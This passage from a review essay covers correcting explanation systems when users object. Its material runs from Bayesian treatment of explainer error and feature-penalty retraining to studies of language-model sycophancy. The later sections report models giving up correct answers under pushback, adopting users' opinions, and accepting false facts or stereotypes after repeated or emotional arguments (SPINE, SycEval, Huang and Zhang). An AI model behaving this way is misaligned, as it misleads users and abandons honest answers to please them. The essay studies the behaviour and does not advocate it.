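Suppose the traffic report was wrong, and the driver refused to take Maple because she had just come down Sheridan and found it almost empty. There is traffic on Sheridan in all four rows of the table, so the navigation system would still conclude that she didn't know about the closed lane, rather than treat her refusal as evidence about the road.

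The usual way of setting up the problem builds in this risk. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes the explainee's model as "possibly faulty" and the aim as bringing it closer to the planner's. The planner's model may also be faulty, but the basic method changes only the explainee's model.

The remedy is to include the explainer's own mistakes among the possible causes of an objection. Suppose 90% of a lender's debt figures are correct. Applicants dispute a correct figure 5% of the time, perhaps because they have forgotten a loan, and a wrong one 60% of the time. These numbers are invented too. If an applicant says "My debts are 20%", the probability that the lender's figure is wrong is

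$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.06}{0.105} \approx 0.57.$$

This figure is more likely to be wrong than right, even though nine figures in ten are correct. A lender's system that gave its own errors a probability of zero would never reach this conclusion, because under Bayes' rule a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. It would attribute every objection to the applicant, however many applicants objected.

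An ordinary updating rule, such as the one in the original SNAPE, can make this worse. SNAPE lowers its estimate of a listener's expertise when she reacts negatively, and an objection to the simplest kind of fact counts three times as much as an objection to a fact of complexity 3. This is reasonable if she reacts that way because she doesn't understand. But if SNAPE told an experienced player that Quarto's board has 64 fields, she would object because she knew it has 16, and SNAPE would rate her closer to a beginner.

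Robrecht and colleagues later reported that people who rated their own expertise higher gave more positive feedback, but found no correlation between expertise and negative feedback. SNAPE-PM therefore estimates expertise from positive feedback alone. It still treats a negative reaction as a sign that the listener hasn't understood the fact being explained. The 2026 paper defends the focus on understanding by saying that people rarely express approval or disapproval of something as objective as the rules of a board game. That may be true of Quarto, but people often object when they are refused a loan.

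Mistakes of this kind can also compound. CORE, the course adviser, gave more weight to what a student said about subjects she was likely to know. If a system did this and also treated each objection as a sign of ignorance, an applicant whose first objection was right would find it harder to convince the system the next time she objected.

A system can't always tell which kind of objection it has received. *Finding Uncommon Ground*, by Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, gives the example of a household robot that leaves a birthday cake on the patio. A person asks, "Why did you put the cake outside?" She may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cool today. Or she may know both and still think a cake shouldn't be kept outdoors.

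Spillner and colleagues propose that the robot remember earlier conversations and use them to judge which part of its reasoning is probably new to her. If she has just come in from the patio and complained of the cold, it shouldn't tell her the temperature. They also mention the simpler method of asking what she expected. The answer "in the fridge" suggests that she doesn't know how big the cake is, while "anywhere but outside" suggests that she disagrees with the robot's choice.

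A system should keep what the user said separate from what it infers about her. Moore and Paris's planner already stored the conversation and the user model separately, though they left open when information should pass from one to the other. An objection should change the user model only after the system has checked it. The navigation system can record at once that the driver disputed the traffic report, but it should check the report before recording that she was unaware of the traffic. If Sheridan turns out to have been clear, the system has learned nothing about gaps in her knowledge, and it has a reason to give her word more weight the next time she disputes a report.

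## When should a rejected explanation change the system itself?

If the driver is right that Sheridan is clear, the navigation system only has to correct its traffic report. Some objections require a bigger change, because a system can reason badly from correct facts, or reason well but give a false account of its reasoning.

Suppose a lender's software refuses an applicant and gives as its reason that she has moved house four times in three years. She replies, "That can't be right." Her objection could reveal any of three faults.

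| Fault | What happened in her case | What the lender should change |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation misreports the system | The model refused her because of her debts and barely used her moves | The method that produces explanations |
| The system used a bad reason | The model counted her moves against her, but moving house is a poor guide to repayment | The model |
| A fact in the data is wrong | She moved once, and the lender mixed up her file with someone else's | Her record, and then the decision if it depended on the error |

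She may also be mistaken, in which case the lender has nothing to fix except perhaps its wording or its assumptions about what she knows.

The wrong remedy can leave the fault in place. If the explanation is false and the lender retrains the model to ignore how often applicants move, the model loses a factor it hardly used, and the applicant still doesn't know why the lender refused her. If the reason is bad and the lender only updates her file, the model will still count frequent moves against the next person.

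The lender can test for a false explanation by changing the number of moves in a copy of her file and running the model again. If the result stays the same, her moves probably weren't the reason. To check that the number of moves is correct, the lender needs documents such as old leases. A bad reason is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires evidence about other borrowers.

Explanations are sometimes false. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors, so that a neural network could use either to sort the cases into two classes. Its accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test cases, so it was evidently relying on the flowers. Yet LIME, a popular method for explaining predictions, identified only a tumor measurement as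 important, so a doctor reading its explanation would have had no reason to object.

Ross and colleagues also describe a well-known case in which a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients learned that asthma was a sign of lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital records were accurate, but patients with asthma had done well because they had received better care. A hospital that used the model might have withdrawn that care. A doctor who objected to the model's reason would have been right, and correcting a patient's record would not have helped.

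### Editing the reasons a classifier shows

The most direct way to remove a bad reason is to let the user edit it. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a program called EluciDebug for this purpose (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015). It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows which words led to the prediction and how the size of each folder affected it. A separate chart lists every word the program uses, with a bar for each folder showing how strongly the word counts toward that folder. The user can add a word, remove one, or drag a bar up or down.

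This works because the program uses a simple model, naive Bayes, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder. For word $n$ and folder $c$, the estimate is

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}.$$

Here $F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word appears in messages the user has already put in the folder. The term $p_{nc}$ is an extra count, normally 1, that stops a word from having a probability of zero because it hasn't appeared there yet. The sums add these counts for all the words.

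Dragging a word's bar changes the extra count that the program adds for that word, which starts at 1. Suppose the program uses ten words, which appear 90 times in the hockey folder, and three of those are "Canadian". The probability of "Canadian" is then (1 + 3)/(10 + 90), or 4%. If the user drags the bar until the extra count is 5, the probability becomes 8/104, or about 7.7%, as if she had shown the program four more uses of the word. When she later files more messages, the program adjusts the extra count in proportion, so that her correction keeps its effect.

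Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The program started with only ten sorted messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty participants used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only put messages in the right folders.

The researchers scored the resulting classifiers with F1, a standard measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1. The full program's users averaged 0.85 and the others 0.77, even though the full program's users filed only 47 messages each, compared with 182. The full program's users also scored higher on a test of how the program worked, with 15.8 points out of 24 against 10.4.

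Editing reasons did not always produce a better classifier than filing messages alone. When the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the filed messages, instead of a short list, the classifiers from people who had only filed messages scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87. Corrected reasons seem most valuable when examples are scarce or expensive.

Kulesza and colleagues recommend that a system always honor the user's feedback, since people stop giving it if it seems to have no effect. They also recommend unlimited undo, because a user's edits can make predictions worse. This advice works well for a mailbox because its owner decides what belongs in each folder. A lender can't apply it as directly, because an applicant doesn't decide which facts predict repayment.

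### Teaching a model that something doesn't matter

Most neural networks have no list of words for a user to edit. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method called CAIPI that can correct any kind of classifier by changing its training data. It repeats five steps:

1. CAIPI selects a case that it expects to learn a lot from, often one it is unsure about.
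2. It predicts the label and explains the prediction with LIME, which varies the case slightly many times and fits a simple model to the results.
3. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation relies on something irrelevant, the user marks that feature.
4. For each marked feature, CAIPI makes copies of the case that have the same label but different values of the feature.
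5. It adds the case and the copies to the training data and retrains the classifier.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a past borrower repaid, basing the prediction partly on the fact that he never moved house. A loan officer marks the number of moves as irrelevant. CAIPI then adds copies of the borrower's file to the training data with one, three and six moves, all labeled "repaid". A model that relies on the number of moves will now tend to get some of these copies wrong, so training pushes it towards other features.

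The method targets models that are right for the wrong reasons, a problem that correct labels alone may not fix. Teso and Kersting demonstrated this with small colored images that could be sorted by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Every image in one class satisfied both rules and every image in the other satisfied neither, so the labels didn't show which rule was intended. With corrections, one type of classifier moved towards whichever rule the researchers chose. Another type, less suited to rules that use only a few features, hardly changed.

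Another test of the copies used pictures of clothing, each with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the correct answer during training but was random in the test. Without corrections, a neural network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%.

These figures come from perfect corrections, because the "user" was a program that marked every misleading pixel and no useful ones. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when real people might make mistakes, but they did not test this.

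CAIPI copies a case only after the user has confirmed its label, but the applicant who moved four times disputes hers. The lender doesn't know whether she would have repaid, because it never gave her the loan. Labeling her copies "won't repay" would train the model to repeat the refusal she objected to. The lender would do better to use the files of past borrowers, because it knows whether they repaid.

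### Penalizing a bad reason

A developer can also build the correction into the training itself. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross and colleagues added a term to the loss that grows when the network relies on features someone has marked as irrelevant:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

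The first term rewards right answers and the second rewards right reasons:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log q_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log q_{nk}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the features. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $q_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class. The value of feature $d$ in example $n$ is $x_{nd}$. The mark $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has judged that feature irrelevant to that example, and 0 otherwise. The network's parameters are $\theta_i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

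The "right answers" term is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct class. The "right reasons" term contains a derivative, which measures how much the network's output would change if a feature changed slightly. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ restricts the penalty to marked features. If someone marks the number of house moves in a borrower's file, the loss rises when a slight change in that number would change the network's prediction for that borrower. The last term is a standard way to keep a network's parameters small.

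The penalty only discourages the use of marked features, so a network can still use one if that improves its answers enough. Ross and colleagues chose this deliberately because even an expert's marks may be imprecise. They advise setting $\lambda_1$ so that the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about the same size. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the "right reasons" term outweighs the other and the network does no better than guessing.

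The researchers tried this on handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit during training but was random during testing. The network scored 96% on ordinary digits but only 55% on the digits with squares. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, it did about as well as on ordinary digits.

People who object to an explanation can often tell that a reason looks wrong without knowing which reason would be right. When nobody has marked any features, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, marking the features it relied on most, and training another that is penalized for using them. Repeating this produces several networks that may be similarly accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. In the digits example, the second network had already stopped relying on the squares.

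The method has limits. The derivative describes only small changes, and a mark on a single pixel may mean little to a person. A network can also replace a marked feature with a closely related one. If people who move often also tend to change jobs, a model that can no longer use house moves may penalize the same applicants for their employment records.

### Sugar beet leaves

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) shows how such a correction works on real scientific data. The researchers trained neural networks to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot. They cut small discs from the leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them. One network used ordinary color images, and another used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light.

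The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Heat maps of the image regions behind its predictions showed that it was identifying infected leaves from the agar around them. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, but that difference would not help the network identify an infected leaf in a field.

A biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained both networks with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty. They also tested the hyperspectral network on images whose background they had replaced with a uniform value, so that the network could not use the background to get the answer.

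| Network and test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Color, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by its own average | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction appears to have made the network worse on the original test images, but those had the same informative backgrounds as the training images. The benefit appeared only when the background stopped being informative, so anyone who relied on the original test would have dismissed the biologist's objection. A lender could make the same mistake if it tested the importance of house moves on more of its own records, since any quirk in how it collected them would affect the test too. Borrowers from another lender or another period would provide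 a better test.

The biologist could recognize a wrong reason without knowing the right one. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, and even an expert couldn't be sure what a good explanation would look like for the early stages of the disease. After the correction, the hyperspectral network often focused on the spots, which it had mostly ignored before, and it could still classify samples without visible symptoms.

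Whatever settings the researchers tried, the correction didn't fully stop the network for color images from using the background, probably because ordinary color reveals less about the disease. The replaced backgrounds are also only a substitute for images of leaves in real fields. Schramowski and colleagues note that the approach depends on accurate explanations of what the network used and truthful corrections from users.

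These networks are tiny next to current language models, whose explanations can also be harder to correct. A biologist can mark an area of an image, and a loan officer can mark a field in a form. A language model's explanations are sentences, and a sentence such as "people who move often are less settled" may not correspond to any part of the input that a user could mark. It also may not describe what produced the answer. Training the model never to write that sentence could remove the evidence of a bad reason while the model still relies on it.

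### Asking what is wrong

In all these methods, someone has already worked out that the reason is at fault. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue for finding this out. Its agent advises people on habits such as exercise. In the paper's example, the agent recommends a run, and the user answers, "I don't want to go running because it is raining."

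This could mean that the agent didn't know about the rain, that it should avoid recommending runs in the rain if there is an alternative, or that it should never recommend them. Each possibility requires a different change.

The agent keeps facts it treats as certain, rules for making assumptions, and an order of preference among possible outcomes. It first states the goal, action and circumstances behind its advice, and the user selects the part that is wrong. If that part follows from the facts, the agent shows the smallest set of facts that implies it, and the user removes any that are false. If it was only an assumption, the agent asks what it should have considered instead.

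Suppose the user answers "yoga". The agent then looks for the reason it didn't recommend yoga:

- If yoga was possible but ranked below running, the agent shows her the ranking and she can change it.
- If no rule ever leads to yoga, the agent asks when it should suggest yoga and adds a rule.
- If a rule for yoga exists but something blocked it, the agent shows her the obstacle, which she can correct or question further.

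Wolff and colleagues say their dialogue is meant to let the user scrutinize the agent's reasoning, not to persuade her. This is a clear advance on PEA's planner, which could only look for a better way to defend its advice. But they haven't tested the dialogue with users, and it only works for systems that reason with explicit rules. They also don't say how the agent should distinguish a permanent change from an exception for one rainy day.

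The system can also question the correction. *Talking Back* (2025) describes skeptical learning, in which a program challenges a user whose new answer seems to conflict with an earlier one. If a loan officer marks one application as safe after marking a very similar one as risky, the program shows both and asks about the difference. The officer may withdraw the new answer or change the old one. *Talking Back* suggests that the officer could also explain the difference, for example by noting that one applicant has much larger savings, and that the program should learn from both the explanation and the label.

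### What asking for corrections does to people

Asking people for corrections affects how they see a system, sometimes for the worse. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half saw the three words that most influenced each prediction, and half saw no explanation. Within each half, some gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label, and some named the words that should have mattered.

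In the first experiment, the model was only about 76% accurate. Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, apparently because they showed how poor the model's reasons were. Letting people give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. The worst combination was therefore to show people bad reasons without letting them correct those reasons.

With the second model, which was about 94% accurate, neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected frustration. But people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who got no explanation and gave no feedback.

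Many participants also expected improvement that nobody had promised. In the first experiment, 82% of those who gave feedback thought the model would now correctly label an email it had got wrong, as did 53% of those who gave no feedback. An applicant who objects to a lender's reason may also assume that the lender has fixed the problem, so the lender should tell her what it will do with her objection.

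Other experiments found that giving feedback can reduce trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 pictures in which a system had drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone judged whether the boxes were right. Some also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and believed that the system would learn from their corrections. The researchers had actually scripted its accuracy to rise, fall or stay the same.

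The people who fixed mistakes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the work of fixing mistakes made the mistakes easier to remember. The work may also have annoyed people.

Their later results are less clear. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended the face experiment to a total of 107 people, reusing some of the earlier data. Those who fixed boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. Fixing boxes had no statistically significant effect on trust or estimates of accuracy, although the abstract reports that both fell. Whether people believed the system was learning from them made no detectable difference.

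In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, some participants edited the list of words behind a system's decision to label a text as history or computer science. Editing the list had no significant effect on their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think these results differed because the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion, so people felt they were adapting the system rather than correcting its mistakes.

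That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether they used texts or pictures. It also fits poorly with Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, in which correcting labels increased trust even though every email had a right answer. The amount of work may matter more, since choosing between hockey and baseball takes less effort than redrawing boxes. If so, a lender should let applicants object when they want to, rather than make them review every reason.

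### How much should one objection count?

Suppose 10% of the reasons in a lender's explanations are bad. Applicants object to 60% of the bad reasons and 15% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented. When someone objects, the probability that the reason is bad is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.06}{0.195} \approx 0.31.$$

The objection has tripled the probability that the reason is bad, but the reason is still more likely to be sound. In 1,000 explanations with one reason each, applicants would object to 60 bad reasons and 135 sound ones. Automatically dropping every disputed reason would remove more than two sound ones for each bad one, but a lender that ignored objections would miss the 60 bad reasons that applicants had pointed out.

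An objection at this level justifies a check. A reviewer who starts with the disputed reasons will find bad ones about three times as often as one who picks reasons at random. But 40 bad reasons in the example drew no objection, so the lender should check some undisputed reasons too.

If two applicants independently object to the same reason, the probability that the reason is bad rises to about 64%. The increase is this large only because the objections are independent. Ten applicants who object after reading the same angry post about the lender provide little more evidence than one.

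A loan applicant knows her own debts better than she knows whether frequent movers repay their loans, so her objection to a figure about her deserves more weight than her objection to a reason for the decision.

Even experts can object to a good reason because it is unfamiliar. Schramowski and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and found strategies outside the human tradition. If a Go teacher could have marked its reasons as irrelevant, some of its best ideas might have been removed.

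Other objections reflect prejudice. A loan officer who distrusts part-time workers might mark their steady income as irrelevant. CAIPI would create the altered copies just as it would for a sound correction, and the model would learn to give that income less weight. The lender should therefore record who made each correction and why, and have someone else review it.

Applicants also have an interest in the result. Nearly everyone the lender refuses would benefit if it dropped the reason for the refusal, while people it approves have little cause to complain about a bad reason in their favor. If the lender corrected only the reasons people objected to, it would gradually become too lenient, so it should also examine the reasons behind its approvals. Training a model directly on whether people accept its explanations would be riskier still, because it could make the model sycophantic.

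### When one correction affects everyone

An EluciDebug user who drags the wrong bar affects only how her own email is sorted. A lender uses one model for thousands of people, and how many of them a correction affects depends on the fault. If the applicant's file is wrong, the lender can correct it without affecting anyone else, though it should check whether the same source supplied errors to other files. If the method of explanation is at fault, improving it changes the explanations everyone receives but not the lender's decisions. If the model is at fault, retraining it can change the decision for anyone.

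Suppose the lender confirms that house moves are a bad reason and removes them from the model. Some people the old model would have refused will now get loans. Others, who never moved and barely qualified, will now fall below the threshold, even though they objected to nothing. Before it adopts the new model, the lender should run both versions on past applications and see whose results change. It should also keep the old version in case the new one turns out worse, but this is a weaker safeguard than EluciDebug's undo button, because restoring the old model won't get back a house that someone lost while waiting for a loan.

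A single user should not be able to change certain rules. Wolff and colleagues expect their agent to need protected knowledge, because a user's change could make the agent less useful or even unsafe. An exercise program should let a user say that she hates running, but not let her delete the rule that she should rest after heart surgery. A lender's protected rules might include legal limits on what it may consider.

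The applicant shouldn't have to wait while the lender tests and retrains its model. A staff member can reconsider her application now without counting the moves. If the tests confirm that the reason was bad, the lender should also reopen the cases of other people it refused for that reason, including those who never complained.

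## How do language models respond when a user rejects their explanation?

A language model can read an objection in ordinary English and reply in ordinary English, which PEA and CORE could not do. It can also change its answer, though it may do so too easily. PEA's planner could never retract its advice about SETF, even if it was wrong.

Suppose a lender's chatbot tells an applicant that her debts are 45% of her income, and she replies, "That's wrong." The chatbot should keep the figure if it is right and correct it if it is wrong. A useful test has to cover both cases, because a chatbot that always gave way would pass a test that used only wrong figures, and one that never gave way would pass a test that used only right ones. Most experiments test a similar situation, with answers rather than explanations. The model answers a question, the user objects, and the researchers see whether the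 answer changes.

### Opinions and challenges

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models first judged whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. The researchers then replayed each conversation with one more line from the user and asked for the verdict again. The added line either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the verdict without proposing another. The researchers also replayed the conversation without the added line and subtracted the verdict changes that happened anyway.

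| Model | Extra changes after a fairly confident opposite opinion | Extra changes after a mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

The models' rankings for giving way to challenges were almost unrelated to their rankings for adopting a user's opinion. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly ever gave way when challenged but often adopted a user's opinion, which a developer who tested only challenges would miss. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answer in either case.

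The effects were largest on stories where a model had given mixed verdicts when asked repeatedly. An opposite opinion moved it about 40 points more on these than on stories where its verdicts had all agreed. This is partly reasonable, since a close call should be easier to tip. But Claude Sonnet 5 also changed some verdicts that had looked settled. In one story, the narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. The model had judged this acceptable 21 times out of 21, but it changed its verdict to wrong after one sentence of disagreement.

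These stories have no agreed right answers, so a changed verdict could be an improvement. Huang and Zhang therefore also gave six of the models arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 51 points after an opposite opinion and 65 after a mild challenge. It did this by redoing the calculation. Without an objection, 15% of its replies showed numerical work, but after most of the polite objections, 70% to 91% did, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom recalculated before changing its answer, and after an opposite opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

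A weakness of early work on this problem was that it counted changed answers, a measure that would have treated the two models alike. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven tasks, and simply asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of the answers, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Accuracy fell, but the 46% figure does not show how many of the changes were corrections.

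In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, with rebuttals that ranged from a simple objection to one with a citation. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They moved to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. The researchers call both kinds of change sycophancy, although that is a harsh term for accepting a correction.

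### Room to reconsider

How much a model can write before it answers again may affect whether an objection helps. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, November 2026) tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions. The user always responded, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee limited some replies to 96 tokens (word fragments) and others to 1,024.

With the short limit, the model Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With the long limit, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Each question had four options, so replacing every wrong answer with a random choice from the other three would correct only a third of them. Qwen3-4B exceeded that rate with the long limit, so it was evidently working out some of the answers.

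The overall effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is its initial accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers it fixes and $k$ the share of right answers it gives up, an objection to every answer changes its accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first. With long replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by about 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). The gain disappears when initial accuracy $a$ reaches $c/(c+k)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers corrected and $k$ is the share of right answers abandoned. For these rates, that is 76%. A model with the same rates that started at 95% would lose almost 11 points. More accurate models therefore have to be much more selective about when they change their answers.

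Lee's user objected to every answer, right or wrong, so the objection was not evidence of a mistake. A real applicant is more likely to object when the lender has made a mistake, so her "That's wrong" is a reason to check the figure.

### Errors that survive an objection

Rechecking works only if the model can find the right answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 trivia questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. In further tests on four models, every method that left out the answer fixed fewer than 15% of such errors. An empty objection, such as "I think that's wrong", unsettled right answers without fixing wrong ones.

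This seems to conflict with Lee's result, but the tasks differed. Lee's models were shown the correct option and had room to reason about it, while Tran's had to recall a fact and reply briefly. A lender's chatbot faces both situations. It can find a mistake in adding up the applicant's debts by checking its own file, but reconsidering won't reveal that she has paid off a loan the file still lists, so it has to ask her.

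A model's earlier explanation may also make an error harder to correct. Huang and Zhang inserted worked calculations into conversations as though Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them, some with a mistake in one round. When the user challenged a wrong answer, the model abandoned it 29 to 41 percentage points less often if the conversation included a faulty calculation supporting it than if it included only the wrong result. The model still corrected 57% of the faulty calculations after one challenge and 38% after another, while abandoning only 6% and 4% of the sound ones. The test used 21 problems, and some of its results did not hold up on new ones, so the finding is tentative.

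### Whether the user gave a reason

The models in Tran's study accepted a correct answer when the user supplied it, but they often accepted a plausible wrong one too. They responded to the proposed answer whether or not the user also said the models were wrong.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how four small open models respond to pressure and to evidence. When a model had answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and correct it in the second. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and used the evidence to correct only 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1% of its right answers but corrected only 53.7% of its wrong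 ones.

The researchers then began the same notes with "I think", presenting them as the user's own opinion. All four models corrected fewer answers, and Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 40.0%. Some caution is sensible when an opinion is unsupported, but these notes contained the same evidence as before. An applicant who writes "I think my car loan ended in March, and here is the closing statement" should not do worse than one who only pastes in the statement.

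A model can also be generally willing to change its answers without being good at choosing which ones to change. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) found this when it compared how seven widely used assistants responded to correct and incorrect suggestions from users.

### Twenty-five rounds of disagreement

A user may object more than once. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was mistaken, confident and never allowed to concede. In 100 conversations, the user's question assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. In another 100, it assumed a stereotype about a group of people. The user kept inventing new arguments for up to 25 turns, stopping earlier if the model being tested stated the false belief as a general truth.

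| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Each percentage is the share of conversations in which the model had given in by that turn. The percentages can't fall over time because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave in. The false-fact columns include a few cases in which the model never stated the truth. After five turns, three of the four models had accepted the false fact in at least 42% of conversations. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but someone refused a loan could easily object five times.

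Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns in which the user tried them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. An applicant's distress is a reason for a chatbot to choose its words carefully, but it is not evidence of whether her debts are 45% of her income.

### Where the habit comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that this second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer agreement, replies that agree with them score higher even when those replies are wrong. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues supported part of this account by showing that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences,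 often chose well-written sycophantic replies.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) exam/ined when sycophancy appears during training, using three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The models were first fine-tuned to imitate example replies, then trained on preferences. After the first of these stages, they already scored at least 92% as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

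On the test that involved pushback, the models did worst when they had only been trained to continue text. These early versions gave up between 59% and 78% of their right answers, compared with 43% to 68% for the finished versions. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, however, the finished versions agreed more than the early ones.

This is good evidence that approval is not the whole cause. It doesn't rule out preference training as a cause in commercial models, which are much larger and whose developers use other data. Example replies can also teach a model to agree if the people who chose them liked agreeable ones. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too flattering, as Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) mention in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*.

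Within each model family that Hong and colleagues tested, larger models and versions trained to reason gave in to users less. The researchers also tried different instructions, and telling the model to take a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 64%.

It is hard to make a language model give up fewer right answers under pressure without also making it correct fewer wrong ones. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, this lowered the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up by 33 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers the model used evidence to correct by about 50 points. Training on both skills worked better, though every model still had at least one set of questions on which the two did not improve together. Lee found something similar by adjusting a model's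 internal activity. In Qwen3-4B, the adjustment that stopped the model from giving up any right answers also cut the share of wrong answers it fixed from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Lee made that adjustment on answers given without reasoning, and suspects that the conflict arises partly because the model can't finish thinking. Letting the model write out a check therefore looks more promising than training it to stand by its answers. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect when replies were short.

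### When another explanation does not help

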